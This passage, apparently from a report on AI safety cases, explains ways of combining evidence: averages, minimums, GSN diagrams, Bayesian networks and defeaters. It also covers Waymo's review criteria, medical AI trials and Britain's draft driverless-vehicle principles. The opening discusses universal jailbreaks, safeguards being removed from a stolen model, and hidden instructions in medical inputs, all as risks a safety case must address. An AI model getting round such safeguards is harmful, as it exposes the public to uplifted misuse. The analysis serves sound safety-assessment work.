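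The developer promises to fix the problem, or restrict access, within one month of noticing that the risk is rising towards the threshold. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a repair that takes the full month will be in time only if the developer notices the rising risk within the first two months. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more attempts, which seems optimistic. Both numbers are illustrative, since Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

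They accept that this approach doesn't yet work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests. The weakest part may be the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for it is the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Someone who stole the model could run it without the filters, identity checks or bans, and the developer could no longer restrict access. The safety case therefore also needs evidence about the security of the developer's computers.

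Despite these problems, the example is more useful than an attack success rate alone, because readers can change the number of attempts or the response time and see whether the conclusion still holds. Clymer and colleagues warn against making every value pessimistic, because evaluations that keep raising false alarms would burden developers.

### When weaker evidence is enough

A system that few people can reach may need much less evidence. Suppose only two trusted employees have access to a factory controller, and the company expects one attempted attack in 20 years. Even if half of all attempts succeeded, there would be one successful attack every 40 years on average. A public chatbot could be successfully attacked on its first day, even if only 1% of attempts succeed. If the worst result of an attack on the factory is a ruined batch of product, the company can reasonably spend its money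 on something else.

A developer can make a similar argument if the model lacks dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to cause harm from those based on safeguards. Evidence about jailbreaks matters much less for the first kind, but the developer has to show that the model really can't cause harm.

A claim that a system is isolated from attackers also needs evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues say the "air gap" that supposedly separates safety systems from the outside world is often a myth, because these systems use ordinary hardware and network equipment. A system can also be exposed without any network connection. For example, a hospital's image-reading program may receive scans on a disc from an outside clinic, which Clusmann and colleagues list as a possible route for hidden instructions.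 Giving security a low priority in SMIRK was defensible while it ran in a simulator, but on a real road anyone could put a printed image in front of its camera.

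## How a safety case joins separate measurements into one conclusion

A developer who has tested a system on ordinary inputs, on small groups of people and against attackers has several sets of results but only one decision to make. The simplest way to combine them is to take an average. Suppose a medical program scores 0.98 for validity, 0.40 for security (the share of attacks it withstands) and 0.97 for fairness, and the hospital requires an overall score of 0.75. The average is

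(0.98 + 0.40 + 0.97) / 3 = 0.78,

so the hospital would accept a program on which 60% of attacks succeed.

### Averages and minimums

An average lets a high score for one property make up for a low score for another. With perfect scores for validity and fairness, the program would pass even if its security score were 0.25. But treating all patients equally doesn't keep out intruders. Changing the weights can also change whether a program passes. This one fails if security gets more than about 39% of the weight, and the hospital can't find the right weight by testing the program. The average also has no clear meaning. The validity score is based on patients, the security score is based on attacks, and the fairness score might be one minus the gap between two groups, so 0.78 isn't the share of anything.

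Setting a minimum score for each property avoids these problems. With minimums of 0.95 for validity, 0.90 for security and 0.95 for fairness, the hospital would reject the program and know what the developer has to fix. The minimums should be based on the hazards, as in the braking example, so they can differ between properties and between uses. A security score of 0.40 might be enough for a factory controller that only two trusted employees can access.

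Minimums have drawbacks too. Suppose a program meets twelve requirements and has a 95% chance of passing the test for each. If the tests are independent, it will pass all twelve only 54% of the time, so the developer needs larger tests than it would for a single requirement. Minimums can also miss dangers that come from a combination of properties. A program could withstand 90% of attacks and serve every group well in ordinary use, but the successful attacks could all hurt the same small group.

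Adding results is reasonable when they are in the same unit. If ordinary errors injure three patients a year and attacks injure two, the hospital can compare the total of five with a limit. But to convert a security score into a number of injuries, the hospital would have to know how many attacks to expect. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo approves new versions of its driverless cars, and say that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one number.

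### Drawing the argument

A safety case uses an argument to join the results, and engineers usually draw that argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones, and circles contain evidence. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) diagrams show much the same content with different shapes. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, mentions both notations and recommends adding the context of each claim, including its scope and any assumptions about the system's environment.

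An argument for the sepsis alert might look like this, with invented limits:

- Claim 1: The alert is acceptably safe on this hospital's adult wards. (Context: the current software version and the usual number of nurses.)
- Strategy: Consider each way in which the alert could leave a patient without treatment.
  - Claim 2, validity: The alert and the nurses together miss no more than 5 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Evidence: a trial on the wards with the program switched on.
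  - Claim 3, subgroups: They miss no more than 7 of every 100 in any group at special risk, such as pregnant women or patients with dark skin. Evidence: the same trial, with extra patients from those groups.
  - Claim 4, security: Nobody can alter the program or its inputs without staff noticing within an hour. Evidence: attempted break-ins by a hired team, and checks on the supplier.
  - Claim 5, side claim: Claims 2 to 4 cover every serious hazard, and all the evidence applies to the same system. Evidence: the hazard analysis, and a record of which software version each test used.

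Claim 5 addresses outdated evidence, which no average could detect. Suppose the hired team finds a security hole, the developer patches it, and the patch changes how the program reads oxygen levels. The recorded validity and fairness scores stay the same, but they now describe an old version, so they no longer support claims 2 and 3. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines side claims as additional justification or assumptions that support a step of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

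The diagram's writers must also decide where fairness belongs. The ICO treats fairness and safety as separate top-level goals, each with its own argument. In the sepsis example, the subgroup claim belongs under safety because a missed case can kill. A claim that the program doesn't steer some patients towards more expensive rooms would belong under a separate fairness goal.

### How doubts add up

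Suppose a step in an argument needs five claims to be true, and the assessors think each is 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they aren't independent, the chance could be as low as 75%, which happens when no two claims can be false together and the five 5% chances of being false add up to 25%. It could also be as high as 95%, if the claims are either all true or all false.

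To be 95% confident in all five claims without assuming anything about how the doubts are related, the assessors would need 99% confidence in each. In a longer argument with 20 claims, each held with 95% confidence, joint confidence is 36% if the doubts are independent and could be as low as zero if they are not.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations but no longer do so for general use. The results fall at every level of the argument, largely regardless of its structure, so confidence in the top claim always comes out very low. They now choose the formula according to why a step has several claims.

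Sometimes different kinds of evidence support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the methods are different enough, and get 89.5%. That seems too low, because testing alone gives 95%, and the test results would still support the claim even if the two methods overlapped completely. Bloomfield and Rushby's own lower bound for overlapping evidence is the higher of the two figures, 95%.

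In other steps, the claims cover separate parts of the risk, and a weighted average is appropriate. Suppose one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and everything else for 10%, and the assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident about them. Overall confidence is

(0.6 × 90%) + (0.3 × 95%) + (0.1 × 80%) = 90.5%.

The 90.5% figure is a good estimate of the probability that the system will handle the next dangerous situation. Over several years of use, though, it will probably have to handle all three kinds. The stricter calculation puts the probability that it can do so at 68% if the doubts are independent, and at least 65% in any case. A safety case that reports 90.5% should therefore state which of these probabilities it means.

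Like the averaged score, the weighted average can hide a weak result. If validity, security and fairness each accounted for a third of the risk, confidence levels of 98%, 40% and 97% would again give 78%. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by having assessors calculate only after they have judged every claim sound, and a claim at 40% shouldn't pass that check.

### Bayesian networks and the case against numbers

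A Bayesian network can represent doubts that have a common cause. The analyst draws a node for each uncertain statement and an arrow wherever one statement affects another, then supplies the probabilities, and a program works out the rest. In the sepsis argument, claims 2 and 3 both depend on the trial's records. Suppose the records are 90% likely to be accurate, and each claim is 99% likely to be true if they are and 30% if they aren't. Each claim then has a probability of

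(0.9 × 99%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 92%.

There is an 89% probability that both claims are true, compared with 85% if the doubts were independent. The network is more useful when new information changes confidence in the evidence. If an audit finds mistakes and confidence in the records drops to 50%, confidence in each claim falls to 64.5%, and confidence that both are true falls to 53.5%.

These results are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. A claim that depends on five yes-or-no statements needs a table of 32 conditional probabilities, and in most projects people have to guess nearly all of them.

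Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used related theories that distinguish disbelief from lack of evidence, and one used a weighted average. They found examples of implausible results for nine of the techniques, and had no suitable worked example to adapt for the other three. Some techniques did not show when evidence was missing, and some gave different results depending on how the analyst divided the hazards.

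A simple average has both faults. If a developer has complete confidence about nine hazards and no evidence about a tenth, the average confidence is 90%. If the developer then splits each of the nine into two, the average rises to about 95% without any new testing.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the techniques. One was supported by an experiment with 31 master's students, and another by a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. They concluded that nobody should recommend such techniques for deciding whether to put a critical system into service until researchers had validated them further. Graydon and Holloway's examples don't show that unaided judgement is better. When the students assessed the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-point scale. The technique's results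 differed from the students' answers by about as much.

Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples of problems with both verbal and numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

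Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't work against their new method, partly because assessors check the logic before using any numbers, so an argument with no evidence about a hazard should fail at that point. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the method depends mostly on the logical check. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the approach to general-purpose models, notes that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attached little significance to the absolute values their earlier method gave for high-level claims, and recommended them only for comparisons. A team can use such comparisons to find its weakest claim or choose between two further tests, but a hospital can't use them to decide whether 90% is enough.

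### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's wider approach to safety cases is called Assurance 2.0. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), says that existing methods had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but were proving inadequate for machine learning and for applications where security is the main concern. Under this approach, assessors check the logic, then look for defeaters, and only then consider quantifying the remaining doubt.

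The logical check separates what a test measured from what the result means. Suppose the measured claim is "The program flagged 85 of the 100 trial patients whose records listed sepsis." Moving from that to the useful claim, "The program catches 85% of sepsis cases on these wards," requires an argument about the records and the patients. Epic's first sepsis model had good measured results, but they didn't support a useful claim because the reference diagnoses came from billing codes.

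Assessors can also ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. SMIRK passed all eight of its system tests with the construction worker. A system that failed to brake for him 1% of the time would have a 92% chance of passing all eight, and one that failed one time in eleven would have a 47% chance. Passing is only about twice as likely for the better system, so it is weak evidence that SMIRK is that system rather than the worse one.

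Defeaters are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. People who build a safety case tend to notice whatever supports it, so Assurance 2.0 has them search for defeaters actively, for example by writing a case for the opposite conclusion. The team must then either defeat each defeater or accept it openly as a residual doubt, after showing that the risk is negligible. For the sepsis alert, the record might include these:

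| Defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Nurses look less closely at patients who have no alert | The trial ran with the program switched on, so its results already include this effect |
| The trial missed patients whose sepsis nobody recognised | Review the records of everyone who died or soon returned to hospital |
| A security patch changed the program after the trial | Repeat the trial, or show that the patch cannot affect the risk scores |
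| Someone may invent a new way to alter the inputs | Show that staff would notice and switch the program off before it did harm |

The search for doubts has no natural end, and a team can only record those that somebody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for a finished case is that no credible new information would change the assessment. A case for a simple mechanical interlock might meet that standard, but a claim that an AI model resists all attacks can't, because somebody could publish a new method tomorrow. The last row of the table therefore narrows the claim to how quickly the staff respond. A new attack is less likely to overturn that claim, although it might also hide the signs that staff look for.

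### York's BIG argument: who bears the cost

Improving one property often makes another worse. SMIRK's anomaly filter, for example, reduced ghost braking but made the component miss the construction worker far more often. The designs for complete safety cases differ most in how they handle such trade-offs.

In York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, Habli and colleagues divide the safety case into GSN modules. At the top is an ethical argument that addresses trade-offs and covers benefits, harm, human autonomy and justice. Below it is a safety argument for each complete system, and below that is the evidence about each AI model, which follows AMLAS if the model has a single purpose. Important steps are linked to separate arguments about confidence. For example, one such argument has to justify the belief that the team has identified all the hazardous scenarios.

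Safety has no automatic priority in this scheme. Developers shouldn't achieve it at the expense of fairness or autonomy without good reason. In the justice module, they have to justify every trade-off to the people it affects or to their representatives, such as regulators, and show that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. One method Habli and colleagues suggest is reflective equilibrium, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revise either until the two fit together.

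With SMIRK's filter, people in cars would get most of the benefit and road workers would bear most of the added risk. The developer would have to justify that to the road workers, which would be difficult because the team could simply have included construction workers in the training data.

The lower modules deal with trade-offs inside a model. Habli and colleagues describe a program that learned to recommend drugs for sepsis. In 35% of 2,160 cases, it recommended a sudden large change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of cases. Sudden changes can cause dangerously low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, so the developers added a penalty for them to the program's training, along with a new input about the change in dose. The share fell to 8%. A larger penalty should reduce it further but would leave the program less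 freedom to adjust treatment. In the safety case, the developers would still have to explain why 8% is acceptable when the clinicians' rate was 3%.

The ethical module has no comparable numbers. Habli and colleagues discuss a robot that helps people dress at home, where the user's privacy and safety can conflict. A camera would help the support team notice a fall but would also show them the user undressed. Researchers have developed a formal language for writing rules about such conflicts, which lets software check the rules for contradictions. Still, Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. Two conscientious panels could therefore study the same case and disagree about whether a trade-off is fair.

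### The 2026 templates: rules set in advance

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, rely more on rules that the developer sets beforehand. Their team, mostly at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases claimed a system was "no worse" than some alternative without giving a numerical limit or saying whether anyone had checked that the alternative was safe. They published reusable templates in January 2026 that require these details. Four patterns show how to use the templates when:

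- developers discover a model's abilities only by testing it
- there are no certain right answers to test against
- the system keeps changing
- several numerical thresholds apply at once.

The pattern for several thresholds requires the developer to declare in advance how the results will be combined, allowing for uncertainty and for correlations between them, and to justify which threshold takes priority when they conflict. Under this pattern, the SMIRK team would have had to decide before the final test whether the limit on false positives or the limit on repeated misses mattered more, because neither version of the component met both. The team also couldn't have applied a 3% limit to the results when the written requirement allowed 1%.

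Declaring the rule in advance makes it harder to choose one that suits the results, but it doesn't guarantee a good rule. A developer could declare that it will average validity, security and fairness, and the program with a security score of 0.40 would pass again. The pattern for cases without right answers recommends combining three families of measurements into one index of risk. A developer who uses it should also set a minimum for each family.

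Lee and colleagues tried that pattern on a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Two human reviewers normally score each bid, and in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. Across 200 synthetic cases, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pairs 2.8%, against a limit of 5%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

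The figures only weakly support that conclusion. If the percentages count bids, each comes to about six out of 200, and a process with a true rate of 5% would produce six or fewer about one time in eight. The limit is also ambiguous, because Lee and colleagues define it for the difference between the two processes but apply it to the new process's own rate. If it applied to the difference, the AI pairs could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still pass. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't establish fairness, since an AI reviewer that shared its human colleague's prejudices would agree with that colleague more often. The paper defines risk in terms of nine properties, including security, privacy and fairness, so a better result for consistency shouldn't be enough without separate results for the others.

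### Waymo's twelve criteria: a board decides

Waymo combines its evidence through a formal review, which it carries out before major software updates, new vehicles or new areas of operation. Favarò and colleagues published the twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What the review examines |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
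| 2. Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could cause |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | How well the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive driver |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
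| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars, slow driving and delays to others |
| 7. Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic rules |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injuries, including the search for new ones |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, which reviewers rate by the worst plausible result |
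| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, with deadlines for resolving them |
| 12. Field safety | Problems that appear in service, and whether to suspend operations |

Validity falls mainly under the third, fourth and fifth criteria. Security has its own criterion, based on how feasible an attack is and how severe its consequences would be. Reviewers may also consider how likely someone is to try, if they have the information. Because that estimate is optional, the assessment doesn't depend on guessing the number of attempts. The company then has to analyse and reduce any substantial risk or refer it to others.

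No criterion is specifically about fairness, though the eighth comes closest. Under it, reviewers collect notable events from all the other criteria and judge whether the car's behaviour near vulnerable road users meets targets that depend on the context. This helps prevent good results with other cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. But the published criterion doesn't mention children, skin tone or unusual clothing, so reviewers could satisfy its wording without checking the groups that pedestrian detectors are known to miss or might miss.

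Each method has a responsible expert, who recommends targets and reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the release decision. It also approves the targets, which the company sets or reconfirms before each evaluation. No criterion takes priority over the others, and failing one doesn't automatically block a release, although single events have blocked releases.

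The board can also approve a release with restrictions, an option that neither an average nor a set of minimums provides. It can exclude dense fog, limit the fleet's total mileage, shift more driving to familiar cities or introduce the software gradually. If an update made the cars better with cyclists but worse in fog, the board could approve it for clear weather only. Restrictions work less well when the car can't easily avoid the people at risk. A company with a filter like SMIRK's could keep its cars away from known roadworks, but it couldn't predict every place where someone might be wearing work clothes.

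Unlike in the sepsis example, Waymo uses its safety case to argue that its approval process is reliable, and each new release then goes through that process. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, make "absence of unreasonable risk" the case's top-level goal. They assess whether the overall argument and the evidence from each method are credible, and whether the company has put the methods into practice. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the safety case documents and tests the company's whole process for managing safety, and that crash data from the road later show whether the predictions were right. To reduce bias, safety experts who don't run the methods write the case, and another internal reviewer checks it.

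The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the decisions. Favarò and colleagues don't include the targets in their paper. They say industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks after a more precise discussion of what to measure. Without the targets, a reader can't tell whether the board has accepted a serious weakness in one criterion because the others looked good. All three levels of decision-makers also work for the company that benefits from a release.

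A developer could combine the best part of each design. It could set a minimum for every serious hazard and every group at risk before testing, and allow trade-offs only above those minimums. It could then ask the people who would bear more risk whether the trade-off is acceptable, and restrict the release where the evidence is weakest. For SMIRK, the limit on missed pedestrians would apply to each type of pedestrian separately. The component would fail because it exceeds the limit for construction workers, regardless of the reduction in ghost braking.

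## How good is good enough: acceptance rules and what regulators require

A separate limit for each type of pedestrian would have exposed SMIRK's weakness, but somebody still has to choose the limit. A test can show that a program misses 4% of sick patients, but that result can pass under one acceptance rule and fail under another.

### Different rules for one alert

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to switch on the sepsis alert. For every 1,000 patients with sepsis, the hospital counts the people seriously harmed by late treatment or by unnecessary treatment after a false alarm. The figures are invented.

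| | Late treatment | Unnecessary treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This hospital today, without the alert | 43 | 2 | 45 |
| The average hospital, without the alert | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| This hospital with the alert | 40 | 8 | 48 |

The simplest rule sets a fixed maximum risk. If the hospital tolerates up to 50 cases of serious harm, the alert passes with 48. The rule protects patients however bad the alternatives are, but it gives the hospital no reason to reduce that number from 48 to 30.

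The British rule is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a hospital could cut the number of people seriously harmed from 48 to 42 by adding a night-time check by a senior nurse, at a cost of £30,000, or £5,000 for each person spared. The hospital could refuse only if the cost were grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which would be hard to argue here. Regulators often combine this rule with a fixed maximum. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

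A third rule requires the new system to be at least as safe as what it replaces. The alert fails this rule because 48 is more than 45. The nurses at this hospital are better than most, and the alert makes the results slightly worse. With the night check added, it would pass.

Another rule requires the system to be better on balance than human performance, which engineers call a positive risk balance. Compared with the average hospital, the alert passes easily, even without the night check. The result depends heavily on which humans the hospital chooses for the comparison. The rule also allows gains for some people to offset losses for others. Compared with today, the alert spares three patients late treatment and harms six more with unnecessary treatment.

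Medical trials use two further versions of these rules. One is a performance goal, a fixed score the program is meant to reach, such as catching at least 80% of sepsis cases. In the trial described at the start, the alert caught 85 of 100 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 91%. It would pass if the rule considered only the 85% estimate, but fail if the rule required the whole interval to be above the goal.

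A non-inferiority margin is how much worse a new method may be than the old one and still count as good enough. With a margin of 10%, the hospital could accept up to 49.5 cases of harm, compared with 45 today, so 48 is again within the limit. But if these results came from a trial with 1,000 sepsis patients in each group, the data would be compatible with anything from 28% less harm to 59% more, and the alert would fail because the increase could exceed 10%. Even if the alert were exactly as safe as current practice, the trial would need about 37,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that any increase in harm is within the margin.

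### Two medical trials

IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to screen for a disease without a clinician reading the image. It had to meet a performance goal, and its developers agreed to aim for a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) of 82.5%.

In the trial that led to its authorisation in 2018, the system caught 173 of 198 people with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). Both estimates were above the goals, but the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%. To raise the lower end to 85% at the same sensitivity, the trial would have needed about 730 people with the disease, nearly four times as many. The system also couldn't grade the photographs of about 4% of participants, and a clinic has to send such patients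 to a specialist.

A program that misses one case in eight can still find disease in patients who would otherwise go unexamined, even if a careful eye specialist would miss fewer. The FDA noted at the time that about half of Americans with diabetes didn't see an eye doctor every year. A fixed goal doesn't account for this benefit, or for the risk that patients who would have seen a specialist stay away because the program cleared them.

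MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, used a non-inferiority margin. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI program scored each mammogram, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal result and the next screening. Counting these cancers avoids having to biopsy every woman to find out what the readers missed.

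The results, published in January 2026, were these:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just below the 20% margin, so the AI-supported method passed. A 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The researchers were prepared to accept that risk for a method that reduced readings by 44%. Statistics can't settle whether the trade is worthwhile, and a country with plenty of radiologists might choose a smaller margin.

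Margins can also add up. If a hospital replaces its screening method three times, and each new method has 20% more interval cancers than the one before, the last will have 73% more than the original. Each replacement could pass its own trial, if the trial were large enough. The remedy is to compare every new method with the original as well as with its predecessor.

The FDA has no general pass mark for AI devices. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers test on data representing the intended patients, report confidence intervals and results for subgroups, and plan how to detect a decline in performance after release. Under separate guidance, the agency can approve future changes to a program in advance if the manufacturer specifies the changes, the tests and the score each new version must reach. The agency judges whether that score suits the intended use.

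### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The secretary must consider the principles when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself, and must report every year on how the whole fleet compares with them.

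The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains a draft dated 17 June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Parliament must approve the final version, and the government expects the rest of the framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

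A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, and an invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while the rest have six. The average is

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 6) = 1.5.

A driverless car with 1.2 injury crashes per million miles would have 20% fewer than the average driver but 20% more than a careful driver.

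Before the Act, the Law Commissions reviewed the subject and offered this standard alongside two others: being as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer than average. All respondents wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

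Nobody has measured the crash rate of careful and competent drivers as a group, so the Department for Transport describes them by what they do, in ten draft principles. Vehicles should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and behave predictably. They should also improve safety for everyone, interact safely with other road users and with the emergency services, stay within the limits of their design, and suit the territory where they operate. The agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have already adapted the framework examiners use to assess human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment based on a more skilled driver, good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

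The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will be safer overall. This is the weakest step in the argument. A driving test of less than an hour works for people partly because the examiner can assume a great deal, for example that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a coat will also stop for one in a reflective jacket. SMIRK's results show that a machine may stop for the first but not the second. A vehicle could display every behaviour listed in the assessment and still have a gap that no human driver would have. Some respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence made the related point that automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

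The assessment therefore has to cover far more situations than a human driving test, including ones that people find easy. The draft allows for this by letting developers submit evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. But the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough.

### Why the British draft has no number

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport gave several reasons for refusing:

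- Showing that a vehicle meets such a target takes a lot of driving, and British trials are too small and too local to provide it in the short to medium term.
- A fair benchmark is hard to set, because risk differs between types of road, official statistics miss some collisions, and some police forces have had problems with their records.
- Collisions are a lagging measure, so the secretary wouldn't know when authorising a vehicle whether it had met the target.

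The last reason is convincing for deaths and serious injuries before release, but much less so for the annual report, which comes after release. The shortage of data is also less severe for some outcomes than for others. In the US insurance institute's study of Waymo, human drivers had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. If a British fleet drove 5 million miles with only one injury crash, its rate would be at most 0.95 per million miles with 95% confidence. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 50,000 miles each. However, the 1.49 figure is for the average driver, and British roads would need their own figure.

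The government will still face the difficulty of setting a benchmark, because the Act requires the secretary to assess whether driverless vehicles have made the roads safer than they would otherwise be, which means estimating how many collisions human drivers would have had. The government also has a target for British roads as a whole, a 65% reduction in deaths and serious injuries by 2035. It could leave numbers out of the authorisation decision and still publish the benchmark it will use to assess safety afterwards.

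The draft does set conditions for any comparison a developer chooses to make. Data on human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a company couldn't rely only on a comparison with average drivers in Phoenix.

### Is the standard too low?

The most common objection is that driverless vehicles should do better than careful and competent drivers, as the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation argued in CIHT (2026). *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence, reports several versions of this view. Some respondents thought the standard implied accepting today's number of deaths. Others pointed out that machines don't get tired and can detect things people can't, and some expected the public to be less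 forgiving of a machine's mistakes.

The government replied that a higher standard has no agreed definition, would go beyond the new UN rules and would delay the benefits. techUK, a technology trade association, supports the government's chosen standard in its response, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), and calls it "genuinely demanding".

How much the argument about delay matters depends on what developers would do without the stricter rule. Suppose driverless vehicles are ready to take over a share of driving in which 150 people die each year. Under a lenient standard, they start now and cut deaths by 30%, saving 45 lives a year. Under a strict standard, they start two years later and cut deaths by 60%, saving 90 lives a year. If the lenient standard removes the pressure to improve and the vehicles stay at 30%, the strict standard catches up in total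 lives saved after four years, then saves 45 more lives a year for as long as the vehicles are on the road. But if developers would have reached 60% in two years anyway, the strict standard only delays the start, and 90 more people die.

As a compromise, some respondents suggested reviewing the standard regularly as the technology develops. This would allow an early start without making the first generation's performance the permanent minimum. The government would also have to decide what happens to vehicles that met the old standard but can't meet the new one.

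### Groups of road users, and attackers

Principle 6 of the British draft is that driverless vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". These two phrases could set different standards. Suppose the vehicles reduce deaths among car occupants from 100 to 50 but increase deaths among pedestrians from 30 to 33, so total deaths fall from 130 to 83. If "for all" means that every group must benefit, the vehicles fail. If only a disproportionate increase matters, a regulator might accept three more pedestrian deaths because 50 fewer occupants die.

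The consultation document favours the stricter reading, since the department writes that overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group's safety. The principle itself would be clearer if it used the same words. It would also need to define the groups and state how much data would show that a group's risk has risen. (The earlier discussion of worst-group floors covers the choice of a measurable rule.)

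In the call for evidence, 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question wanted a fairness principle. Respondents worried that sensors might fail to recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs, people who move in unusual ways, and children, because of their height. One objection was that fairness has nothing to do with road safety, but it does if unfairness means that vehicles hit some people more often than others. Another was that the UN rules already cover fairness. None of the 80 responses came from a disability group, so people with some of the most relevant experience had little part in this stage.

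Lawyers at the firm Stewarts also criticised the draft's wording. According to Clinch and Chamberlayne, the firm thought vehicles should take active steps to minimise risk, rather than "seek" to do so as the draft says. It also thought that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounded weaker than the careful and competent standard. The second criticism matters for testing because an engineer can check whether a car leaves a cyclist 1.5 metres of space, but not whether it is considerate.

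The principles don't cover cyber resilience, which the government prefers to deal with through vehicle approval and other parts of the framework. Explainability was also excluded. In the call for evidence, 61% of those who answered agreed with this approach to the excluded topics and 26% disagreed. The main objection was that vehicles are checked for approval at one point in time, while attackers keep improving. Some also argued that the existing UN cybersecurity regulation assumes a human driver who could notice a problem and take over.

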